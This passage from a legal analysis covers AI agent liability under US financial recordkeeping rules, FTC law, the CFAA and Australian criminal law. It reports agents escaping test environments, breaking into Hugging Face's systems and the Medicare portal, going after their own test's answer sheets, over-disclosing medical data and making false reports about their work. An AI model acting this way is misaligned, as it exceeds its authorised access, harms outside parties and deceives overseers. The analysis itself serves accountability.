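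The SEC's recordkeeping rule, Rule 17a-4, may change. WatersTechnology's *Are recordkeeping rules ripe for updates?* reports that the rule is back on the SEC's agenda for 2026. In *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, SIFMA, a securities industry group, asks the SEC to narrow the range of communications that firms must keep and to create safe harbours.

### What FINRA expects of agents

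FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warned that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, that their many steps can be hard to trace, and that they may unintentionally store or disclose sensitive data. FINRA suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to require human oversight, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions.

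In the same report, FINRA said firms "may want to consider" storing logs of prompts and outputs. It probably would not have described this as optional if it thought every prompt was already a required record, so the wording is some evidence for the narrower reading of Rule 17a-4, though FINRA was not trying to settle the question.

FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, a quarter of FINRA's member firms have now told it that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The report's suggestions are also more specific, and include narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. The brokerage's agent would meet the last of these if it passes orders to a human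 broker and cannot place them itself.

FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026) makes clear that its observations create no new legal duty. Existing rules still apply, including Rule 3110, which requires a brokerage to have a reasonably designed system of supervision. A brokerage that gave its agent access to payments, kept no logs and had no way to stop it would find it hard to defend its supervision as reasonable, now that FINRA has publicly recommended the opposite.

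### Full logs or less data

Like the clinic's logs, a complete log of the brokerage agent's work holds a second copy of much of the personal data it reads, such as the Social Security number on a tax form. The legal requirements to keep data are still stronger than those to delete it. Rule 17a-4 requires the brokerage to retain even the email that sent one client's details to another. Regulation S-P requires firms to dispose of data carefully but sets no deadline. A brokerage that is unsure whether a prompt is a record therefore has a strong reason to save it and little legal reason to delete it. Commercial incentives also favor keeping data. *AI gives reason for advisors to keep client records longer* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that some advisers now keep client data beyond the required five years because it is useful to AI systems.

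Firms under the FTC's rule face a sharper conflict, because they must log users' activity and also dispose of customer information within two years of last using it for the customer. The exception for legal and legitimate business needs lets them keep some information longer, but the possibility of someday investigating the agent is a weak reason to keep every customer's tax returns.

A brokerage with clients in Europe may also have to comply with the GDPR, which forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The GDPR accepts a legal obligation as a ground for processing data only if it comes from EU law or the law of an EU member state, so the brokerage would have to argue that it has a legitimate interest in obeying the SEC's rule.

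Much of the conflict disappears if the brokerage stops treating the log as one thing. It could keep:

- **Communications**, in full, in the archive that Rule 17a-4 requires.
- **Actions**, as a list of which client file the agent opened, when, for which task and what it did next, without copying the file's contents.
- **Full prompts and outputs**, for tracing faults, with account and Social Security numbers removed and a short deletion date.

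The list of actions would satisfy most of what FINRA suggests about tracking agents. But a client file may change after the agent reads it, so the brokerage also needs earlier versions of the file to reconstruct what the agent saw. The deletion date is legally risky because the prompts may count as records. Diamond and Sheridan suggest that firms wary of compliance risk consider allowing AI only on approved platforms that preserve both prompts and responses. A brokerage that follows this advice needs to guard its prompt archive as carefully as its client files. If the model developer deletes prompts immediately, the brokerage must save its own copy first.

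Limiting what the agent can read helps a brokerage both protect customer data and keep required records. If the client database gives the agent only the form the client asked for, with most of the Social Security number masked, the brokerage can keep the whole exchange for three years, and a thief who steals the log will learn much less.

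## Consumer protection law where no sector rule applies

Suppose a patient pays a company $20 a month for a personal agent that reads her email, pharmacy account and bank statements. The company promises that the agent will never share her information without her permission. She asks the agent to freeze her gym membership until her knee heals. The gym asks for proof of the injury, so the agent sends it her surgeon's whole letter, which also mentions that she takes antidepressants.

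HIPAA does not bind the company, because the company works for the patient and not for a clinic. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act probably doesn't bind it either, unless processing financial data is a large part of its business. HIPAA can cover one of a company's products and not another. Physicians Practice's *HHS OCR's continued enforcement under its Risk Analysis Initiative* (2026) distinguishes a version of ChatGPT for providers, linked to the medical record, from a consumer version.

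The main remaining federal law is section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". It covers most businesses, though not banks or most nonprofits. A company can be subject to both section 5 and a sector rule. The patient cannot sue under section 5, but the FTC can, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

### Deception

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company deceives consumers if it makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is:

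1. likely to mislead,
2. judged from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and
3. material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. The promise to the patient was explicit, and she may well have chosen this agent because of it. The gym episode shows that the promise was false, since she gave the agent permission only to prove a knee injury and it disclosed much more.

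A vaguer promise, such as "reasonable safeguards", would be safer for the company because one leak would not prove it false, and the FTC would have to show which safeguards were missing. A company also needs a reasonable basis for its claims when it makes them. Even the best agent in Guo and colleagues' deliberately hard tests leaked often, so a company that knew of such results would struggle to justify the word "never".

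The agent may also make its own claims about what it did with data. If the patient asks what the agent sent and it replies that the gym received only one page, the FTC could treat that reply as the company's statement, much as the tribunal in *Moffatt* treated the chatbot's answers as Air Canada's.

### Unfairness

If the company promises nothing, the FTC can still argue that its practices are unfair. Under section 5(n), a practice is unfair only if:

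1. it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers,
2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and
3. benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

Congress added this test in 1994, after a long dispute over how much the word "unfair" could cover. In 1978 the FTC tried to ban all advertising aimed at children, partly on the ground that it was immoral. Congress responded by refusing to fund the agency, which shut down for several days. The FTC then stopped treating immorality as a separate ground for finding a practice unfair.

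Injury is the hardest part of the test to prove when there is only a single leak. The patient has lost no money, but the gym's staff now know about her antidepressants. The FTC has treated the exposure of medical data as an injury in itself, but no appeals court has squarely endorsed that view in a data security case. The FTC's case would be stronger if it could show that the agent sends too much data for thousands of users, because small harms to many people can add up to a substantial injury.

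On the second part, the company will argue that she could have refused to connect her mailbox. But she had no practical way to test the agent, and her sister, whose emails the agent also reads, had no say in the decision. A misleading promise makes the injury even harder to avoid, so the same promise can support both a deception claim and an unfairness claim.

The third part favours the company when a precaution would make the agent much less useful. The slow planning procedure that Staab and colleagues tested might be such a precaution. Showing the patient each attachment before it goes out would take her only a few seconds, so the company would find it much harder to justify leaving that step out.

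### *Wyndham*: data security can be unfair

The FTC began bringing cases over poor data security in 2005 and had brought more than 50 by August 2015, according to *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015). Most ended in settlements, so courts rarely examined the FTC's power to bring them. The main exception is *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), decided by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania.

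Hackers entered the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that they took payment card details from more than 619,000 people and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. It also alleged that Wyndham, whose privacy policy promised "industry standard practices", let hotels store card details in readable text and had no firewalls at critical points. At one hotel, the username and password for remote access were both "micros".

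The court rejected Wyndham's argument that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals attack it, because a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if somebody else causes it more directly. That reasoning covers failure A, where a stranger plants an instruction that the company should have expected.

The company's second argument was that the FTC had never told businesses which security measures they needed. This is the standard objection to section 5, and it has some merit, since an engineer can learn very little from the word "unfair" about which measures to use. Congress chose a broad term deliberately. A Senate committee concluded in 1914 that if it listed twenty unfair practices, businesses could invent others. A broad term can also apply to technology that legislators could not have foreseen, such as AI agents.

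The court held that Wyndham needed only to be able to foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair. Section 5(n) required the company to weigh the likely harm to consumers against the cost of better security, and the FTC had published a guide to data security in 2007. After the second attack, Wyndham could hardly claim that it had not foreseen such a finding. But the court conceded that the FTC's earlier settlements did little to clarify what the law specifically required.

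The court also stressed that the FTC had accused Wyndham of having no firewall at critical points, rather than a weak one. A company that sells an agent with no limits on outgoing email would therefore have a poor argument that it lacked notice. The argument would be much better for a company that tested its agent and installed a filter, which then missed the surgeon's letter.

The court in *Wyndham* decided only whether the case could go ahead. The company and the FTC settled in December 2015, with Wyndham paying nothing, so no court decided whether its security had been unfair.

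### *LabMD*: an order must be specific

LabMD was a cancer-testing laboratory. Its billing manager's computer had LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, although company policy forbade it. She had set the program to share her documents folder, which held a 1,718-page file with the names, Social Security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people. A security company, Tiversa, downloaded the file in 2008, offered to sell LabMD its services and, after LabMD refused, arranged for the FTC to get the file.

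The FTC brought a case against LabMD in 2013, even though the company was also subject to HIPAA. An administrative judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not proved substantial injury. The commissioners reversed that decision and ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, cancelled the order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018).

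The Eleventh Circuit assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's careless security was unfair, and traced the unfairness standard to the law of negligence. It objected that the FTC's order did not prohibit any specific conduct. If the FTC later complained that LabMD lacked some safeguard, X, one expert would testify that a reasonable programme needs X and another that it doesn't, and the judge would have no basis in the order for choosing between them. If the judge then required X, the FTC could return to ask for Y. The Eleventh Circuit thought this would leave the judge managing LabMD's business.

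Most of the FTC's existing data security settlements had similar wording, so the ruling put their enforceability in doubt, according to the law firm Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018). The ruling binds only courts in three states, but a company can generally challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so one that sells an agent nationwide could choose the Eleventh Circuit.

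*LabMD* may protect agent companies less than it first appears. The court suggested that the FTC could have enforced a narrow order requiring LabMD to stop employees installing unauthorised programs. Orders to contain an agent are easy to write just as narrowly. For example, the FTC could order a company to block its agent from sending a medical document until the user approves that specific document and recipient. An order to make the agent "respect privacy" would be too vague to enforce, as the order in *LabMD* was.

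The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It must first obtain an order, and a court can then impose a penalty if the company violates that order. At the time of *LabMD*, the maximum was $41,484 per violation, or per day if the violation continued. In 2021 the Supreme Court also held that the FTC can't recover money for consumers under the provision it mainly used to sue in federal court (*AMG Capital Management v. FTC*).

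### GoodRx and the Health Breach Notification Rule

The FTC can seek a penalty for a first offence if a company knowingly breaks one of its rules. For health data outside HIPAA, the most important rule is the *Health Breach Notification Rule*. It requires vendors of personal health records and related companies to notify the people affected, the FTC and sometimes the media after a breach.

GoodRx, which offers drug discounts and online medical care, was the first company the FTC pursued under its Health Breach Notification Rule. The FTC alleged that GoodRx had shared information about users' medications and health conditions with Facebook, Google and others after promising to keep it private. Although no hacker was involved, the FTC treated the sharing as a breach because users had not authorised it, and faulted GoodRx for not reporting it. GoodRx agreed in 2023 to pay $1.5 million without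 admitting wrongdoing. The New York State Dental Association's *FTC Issues Updated Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) notes that the fertility app company Easy Healthcare settled similar allegations.

BetterHelp, an online counselling company, agreed the same year to pay $7.8 million for refunds. The FTC alleged that the company had given advertisers users' email addresses and information from a health questionnaire despite promising privacy. The case rested on section 5 alone, so the payment depended on BetterHelp's agreement. Both companies had shared data as a business practice, whereas an agent's leak is usually an accident.

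The accident would still count as a breach under the notification rule. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Final Rule to Expand Scope* (2024) reports that the FTC voted 3–2 in April 2024 to amend the rule. A breach now expressly includes the unauthorised acquisition of identifiable health information after either a data breach or "an unauthorized disclosure", so the company can cause a breach by sending the data itself. A disclosure is unauthorised if the person whose data it is did not authorise it, and this patient authorised only proof of a knee injury.

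It is less clear whether the rule covers her agent. A personal health record must have the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources, even if the user never uses that capacity, as *FTC Finalizes Changes to Health Breach Notification Rule* explains. Three kinds of agent illustrate the difference:

| Agent | Is the company covered? |
|---|---|
| Health agent that combines data from a patient portal and a fitness watch | Almost certainly, as a vendor of personal health records |
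| General agent that opens the user's health record app to answer a question | Probably, as a related company |
| General agent that finds a surgeon's letter in a mailbox | Open to argument |

The second row follows from the definition of related companies. The definition includes companies outside HIPAA that access unsecured health information in a personal health record or send such information to one, according to Venable's *FTC Announces Final Changes to Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024). In the third row, the company can argue that a mailbox is not a health record, but that argument would weaken if the agent's long-term memory built up a file of the patient's diagnoses and prescriptions.

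If the rule applies, the company must notify the patient within 60 days of discovering the breach. For failure B, this consumer rule is stricter than HIPAA, which lets a clinic avoid notification by showing a low probability of compromise. The company would instead need reliable evidence that nobody at the gym acquired the information, which will be hard to find if a staff member has replied to the email.

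### Fifteen attorneys general write to OpenAI

On 3 August 2026 the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after an OpenAI agent escaped a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They argue that OpenAI may have broken state and federal laws, including those on data privacy and consumer protection, but they do not name any statute (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

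They asked OpenAI to do three things:

- **Preserve evidence** in 11 categories, including material about the intrusion, earlier unauthorised access by its agents, and staff concerns about safeguards.
- **Protect whistleblowers** from retaliation.
- **Stop internal tests** that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking, until it can show that it can run them safely.

The attorneys general did not ask OpenAI to hand over any documents. Their letter is not a lawsuit or a court order, so OpenAI could lawfully have refused to stop the tests. Ignoring the request to preserve evidence would be riskier, because a court can punish a company for destroying evidence it should have kept for a foreseeable lawsuit.

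Consumer protection law is an awkward basis for the complaint. The agent was in an internal test, so no consumer had bought it or relied on a promise about it. A deception claim would need a misleading public statement, perhaps about how safely OpenAI tests its models. An unfairness claim fits better, since the attorneys general allege that OpenAI never confirmed the test environment was isolated and didn't notice when the agent escaped. But under a test like the FTC's, they would still have to show substantial injury to consumers, and the most obvious victim was another company.

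### The FTC's investigation

The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, subpoenas that let it gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. Each ran to more than 50 pages (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). They asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The marketing and privacy documents would help the FTC show what the companies promised, and the others would help it judge whether their practices were unfair.

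In the latest reported step, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that, according to an FTC spokesperson, people at other AI companies had also received such demands.

The FTC's investigation does not mean that either company broke the law. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that the first news reports did not describe any specific conduct under investigation. On the same day as the subpoenas, eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading users about the safety of its chatbot. That case is further along because the states have made formal allegations, which they still have to prove.

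*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC". Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. If the FTC seeks an order requiring such changes, *LabMD* gives it good reason to specify them.

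## When an agent enters a stranger's computer system

In failure D, an agent that is stuck on a task gets into someone else's computer system and uses it. The system's owner may never have signed a contract with the deployer, bought its product or relied on its promises, in which case most of the rules that protect a clinic's patients or a brokerage's clients don't help. The owner's most obvious protection is the criminal law on hacking, which in the United States also lets some victims sue. But legislators wrote that law for human intruders, who generally mean to break in.

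### The Medicare portal

The best-documented case happened in Australia. Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, has an online portal where researchers look up aggregate statistics. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent broke into the Medicare portal.

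The agent had no account or password, but it made the portal's server carry out its instructions. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, other personal information or credentials, deleted data, or set up lasting access. OpenAI was reporting on its own agent, but its account is plausible because the portal exists to publish statistics.

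| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (still 18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

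OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of test and training runs, which may explain the first delay. It is harder to excuse the 29 days OpenAI took to send an email after recording the incident internally. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m., staff noticed it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it was sent. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) covers the government's announcement.

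The deputy prime minister called the incident "relatively minor", though both he and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called it unacceptable. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, wants Australia to prosecute OpenAI, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked whether it expected to have broken the law. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal controls (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

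A government taskforce is considering law enforcement and new legislation. Government agencies have carried out a "rapid review", and the government plans an AI safety law for 2027. No criminal charges had followed by 13 October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

### Hugging Face and Anthropic's three cases

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), reports that they took about 17,000 actions in under two days, with little or no human direction. Their target was the answer sheets for their own test, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. Hugging Face announced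 the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its models as the cause some days later. The incident led fifteen attorneys general to write to OpenAI.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check the records of its own security tests. It found that several Claude models had entered the live systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that had left test environments connected to the internet.

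These cases differ in what the company knew. OpenAI told the models in the July test to hack something and chose to weaken their safeguards. Anthropic also gave its models a hacking exercise, but did not intend them to have internet access. The agent in the Medicare case was only supposed to do research, which makes it the closest of the three to a clinic's billing agent.

### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

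The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from the mid-1980s. It is primarily a criminal law, but section 1030(g) also lets some victims sue. The most general offence, section 1030(a)(2), covers people who obtain information by entering a computer without permission. FindLaw's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* reproduces an August 2026 opinion in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, listed what the victim must prove in a lawsuit over that offence. The defendant must have:

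1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorisation, or beyond the access it was authorised to have,
3. thereby obtained information,
4. from a protected computer, which includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce,
5. and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Suppose the clinic's agent finds a working password and reads files in an insurer's internal system. The last three elements are easily met, because the agent obtained information, the insurer does business across state lines, and the cost of investigating the intrusion counts towards the $5,000. The access was also unauthorised, because leaving a password exposed does not authorise strangers to use it.

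The remaining element is intentional access. The law does not recognise an agent as having intentions, and the office manager who set it to work may not have known that the insurer's internal system existed. California's AB 316 only removes a defence, so the insurer would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

The Act also bars lawsuits under section 1030(g) for negligent software design, so an insurer suing the model developer for training a model that breaks into computer systems would need another kind of claim.

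### Whose access, and whose permission

*Amazon v. Perplexity* deals with the first two elements. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent that can shop for the user. The agent sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its store, and sued in November 2025 after the agent entered anyway. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding that the agent entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

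The district court had precedent for treating Amazon's permission as decisive. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a platform can shut out another company even if users have shared their passwords with it, so the company's access after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorised.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction, holding that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. It did not decide whose permission counts. The Act punishes "whoever" gains access, and the court described the agent as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user entered Amazon's store with the tool's help, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

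The law is therefore still unsettled on whether a user's permission authorises the user's agent. *Power Ventures* remains good law for a company that enters a platform itself. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) suggests that Amazon now relies more on contract law. The Ninth Circuit had pointed out that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms with customers.

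The court limited its ruling to the facts before it and left open whether a company could control an agent closely enough to count as accessing a system itself. It did not address tort claims. The clinic's vendor can take little reassurance from the ruling, because Comet runs on the user's own computer, while a hosted agent contacts the insurer from the vendor's servers. The Hugging Face and Medicare cases involved no outside user, so if anyone accessed those systems, it was OpenAI.

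Failure D does not depend on the unsettled question. If the clinic has its own login for the insurer's claims portal, it can argue that the agent may use that login too. But the clinic never had permission to use the internal system, so it had none to pass on to the agent.

### Recklessness is not enough

Cohen and colleagues suggest a way around the problem of intention. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) applies to a person who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness generally means disregarding a known risk. They argue that a company might meet that standard if it told a highly capable model to exploit software vulnerabilities, disabled its safeguards and left it with some internet access.

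As a description of recklessness this is convincing, at least for the Hugging Face test. But the statute requires recklessness only about the damage. The access must still be intentional, as it must under the neighbouring provisions:

| Provision | Fault required about access | Fault required about damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(2), obtaining information | Intention | No damage needed |
| 1030(a)(5)(A), sending harmful code | No access needed, but the sending must be knowing | Intention |
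| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intention | Recklessness |
| 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intention | None |

The last row weakens the theory because Congress required intentional access even where it punished people for damage they could not have foreseen. When Congress adopted the word "intentionally" in 1986, a Senate committee explained that it wanted prosecutions to focus on people who clearly meant to enter someone else's files without permission. Proof that OpenAI was reckless about its models escaping would not show that it meant them to enter Hugging Face's systems.

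The theory also requires damage, which the Act defines as impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. An agent that only reads the insurer's files has probably caused none. The test file on the Medicare server might be damage in a very technical sense, but a prosecution based on it would be risky.

Cohen and colleagues cite two earlier cases in support. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student released a self-copying program that spread through university, government and military computers much faster than he expected and crashed many of them. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction, holding that the government had to prove he intended the access but did not have to prove he intended the damage. The case shows that a person can be guilty of intrusions that software carries out without further direction, and it would apply directly to a criminal who sends an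 agent to break into companies. But Morris built his program to enter other people's computers, while a clinic that wants a claim paid does not plan to break into anything, and OpenAI meant its models to attack targets inside a test.

In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a remote software update damaged a car's system, which Porsche had not intended. A federal court in Georgia found that the owner had adequately alleged intent under the Act and let the claim go ahead, but it did not find that Porsche had broken the law. Porsche had chosen to send software into the car, even if it expected the update to work. The analogy would therefore fit a clinic that sends its agent into the insurer's portal, where the agent corrupts some files, but not a clinic whose agent enters a system that nobody there chose. Even in the first case, the clinic could answer that it had permission to be in the portal.

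OpenAI wanted its models to break into computers during the test, but that intention was lawful because OpenAI had permission to attack its own test targets. Criminal law sometimes convicts a person who aims at one victim and hits another, and a prosecutor might try to apply that rule to Hugging Face, but there was no unlawful intention to carry over.

Wilful blindness is a better argument. American courts can treat a defendant as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. After the summer of 2026, no leading developer can claim not to know that agents have broken out of tests. If a company repeated the July test with the same set-up and its models escaped again, a jury might well infer more than carelessness. Even then, the company could argue that it knew only that some agent might enter some system, and the Act requires intention, not just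 knowledge.

The Ninth Circuit's opinion, issued one day after the Ballard Spahr alert, weakens the recklessness theory. The court applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and declined to adopt a novel reading far from the Act's purpose of preventing intentional intrusion. The court was discussing access rather than fault, but the same caution would apply to fault.

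Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce a model's safeguards, because a written risk analysis can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. That defence depends on the company having acted on the analysis. If employees predicted an escape in a memo and the company approved the test unchanged, the memo would be strong evidence against the company.

### Enforcement priorities and a proposed amendment

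Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise cases under the Act against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". It specifically mentions people who use agents to obtain data unlawfully for a later criminal or unlawful purpose. Cohen and colleagues think companies may now face criminal and civil exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. That seems too strong. The order can make a prosecution more likely, but a president can't remove an element from an offence, and the word "illegally" presupposes a proven violation.

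Mills reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have announced a bill that would extend the Act to the operators and developers of AI agents. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable for failing to adopt reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do.

Under that bill, the clinic's liability would depend on whether it knew it was running an agent, which it plainly did, and whether the damage was caused recklessly, rather than on whether it meant to enter the insurer's system. The bill would still have to make clear whose recklessness counts, since an agent can neither intend something nor be reckless. The standard for developers is close to negligence.

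### Fault under Australian law

Australian law has a similar difficulty. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer whom Information Age interviewed about the Medicare breach, pointed to the federal offence of unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. Hattie could not say whether anyone had committed it, but called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had the required intention or knowledge, which would be very difficult if nobody had directed or foreseen what it did.

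Section 478.1 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence to intentionally cause access to, or modification of, restricted data, knowing that the access or modification is unauthorised. Data are restricted if an access control system protects them. That excludes the statistics the portal offered to everyone, but probably includes the server's internal files. The offence does not require damage, so the prosecutor would not have to argue about the test file.

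This offence is in some respects easier to prove than the American one. A person "causes" access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, so there would be less argument about whether OpenAI or its software had entered the portal. Starting the agent without the usual safeguards may well meet that test. The Code also has unusually broad rules on companies. A court can attribute the necessary intention or knowledge to a company if its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or if it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance with the law.

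But the explicit requirement of knowledge is hard to meet. A staff member at OpenAI who started a research task on medical spending would have to have known that it would lead to unauthorised access, or at least that this would happen in the ordinary course of events. The rule on corporate culture doesn't remove that requirement. It is meant for a company that has authorised or permitted an offence, and it would be much more useful against one that carried on after seeing its agents break into systems. OpenAI recorded the Medicare incident internally almost two months after the agent's intrusion in June, so its later knowledge can't establish fault at the time of the intrusion.

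Walsh says the solution can be as simple as disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet. That is a strong argument that OpenAI was careless, but carelessness is not enough to prove this offence.

### Who has to tell the victim

Nobody has yet identified a general law that required OpenAI to tell Services Australia about the breach when it found out. Breach notification laws mostly bind the organisation that holds the data, as HIPAA, the GDPR and the American financial rules do. California's general breach law applies to businesses that own, license or maintain the data. This makes sense for an ordinary breach, because the intruder is a criminal who won't report it.

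An agent's deployer or developer, by contrast, may be a legitimate company with complete logs of an intrusion the victim knows nothing about. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's cases had not noticed the intrusions, and neither had the Indian organisations in CERT-In's warning. If the deployer stays silent, the victim's deadline for notifying its customers may not start for months, and the people whose data the agent read can't protect themselves in the meantime.

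In the Medicare case, OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach. If the agent had read patient records, those patients would have waited at least that long to find out. Since it apparently read no personal information, even Services Australia probably had no duty to notify anyone under Australia's privacy law, which requires notice only for breaches of personal information that are likely to cause serious harm.

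One partial exception is Article 14 of the GDPR, which generally requires a controller to inform people within a month when it has obtained their data from someone other than them. If the Spanish clinic's agent copies an insurer's customer files into the clinic's own logs, the clinic may be the controller of those copies, and a regulator could use the rule to make it tell the customers. But the rule is meant to explain how a company uses data, not to warn of an intrusion, and it has exceptions, including one for disproportionate effort. It wouldn't apply if the agent had read only statistics and program files.

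Rules for AI developers don't close the gap either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain critical safety incidents to a state office, but not to the victim. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties about what its models did, which suggests that voluntary notice can work. But each notice is also evidence against the company that sends it, so a smaller deployer with a cautious lawyer might decide to say nothing. The national standards that Australia expects to introduce in 2027 may require AI companies to report it when they mistakenly hack others, according to Information Age. Such a rule would need a deadline that runs from when the company itself discovers the hack. It would also need to specify whom the company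 must contact, since OpenAI's email sat unread in a public inbox for a day and a half.

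## Private lawsuits, contracts and insurance

Suppose an employer asks the American clinic to confirm that a patient attended one appointment. The clinic's agent sends her whole chart, which mentions treatment for alcohol addiction. Her manager reads it, and the promotion he had promised her goes to a colleague. She has lost a raise of $6,000 a year and spent $900 on counselling, and she wants compensation. HIPAA gives her no right to sue, so she needs a claim under state law, most obviously negligence.

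### What the patient has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements:

1. **Duty.** The defendant had to take reasonable care to protect her from this kind of harm.
2. **Breach.** It did not take that care.
3. **Causation.** She would not have suffered the harm otherwise, and the harm was a foreseeable result.
4. **Damage.** She suffered a loss that the law compensates.

The clinic's duty to the patient is easy to establish, because medical practices have long owed patients confidentiality. The vendor and the model developer have never dealt with the patient, and courts disagree about whether a company owes a duty to everyone whose data it holds.

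American lawyers arguing over breach often cite a formula Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which skipping a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but they weigh the same factors. Suppose the agent sends 2,000 attachments a year, one in 500 discloses too much, and each such disclosure does $4,000 of harm on average. The expected harm is $16,000 a year (2,000 × 1/500 × $4,000). If a receptionist could check every attachment for $5,000 a year and catch nearly all the mistakes, the clinic was careless not to have her do it.

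Relying on the agent's own report that it had sent only proof of the visit would be a weak excuse for the clinic, because Shapira and colleagues observed agents making false reports.

### HIPAA as a standard of care

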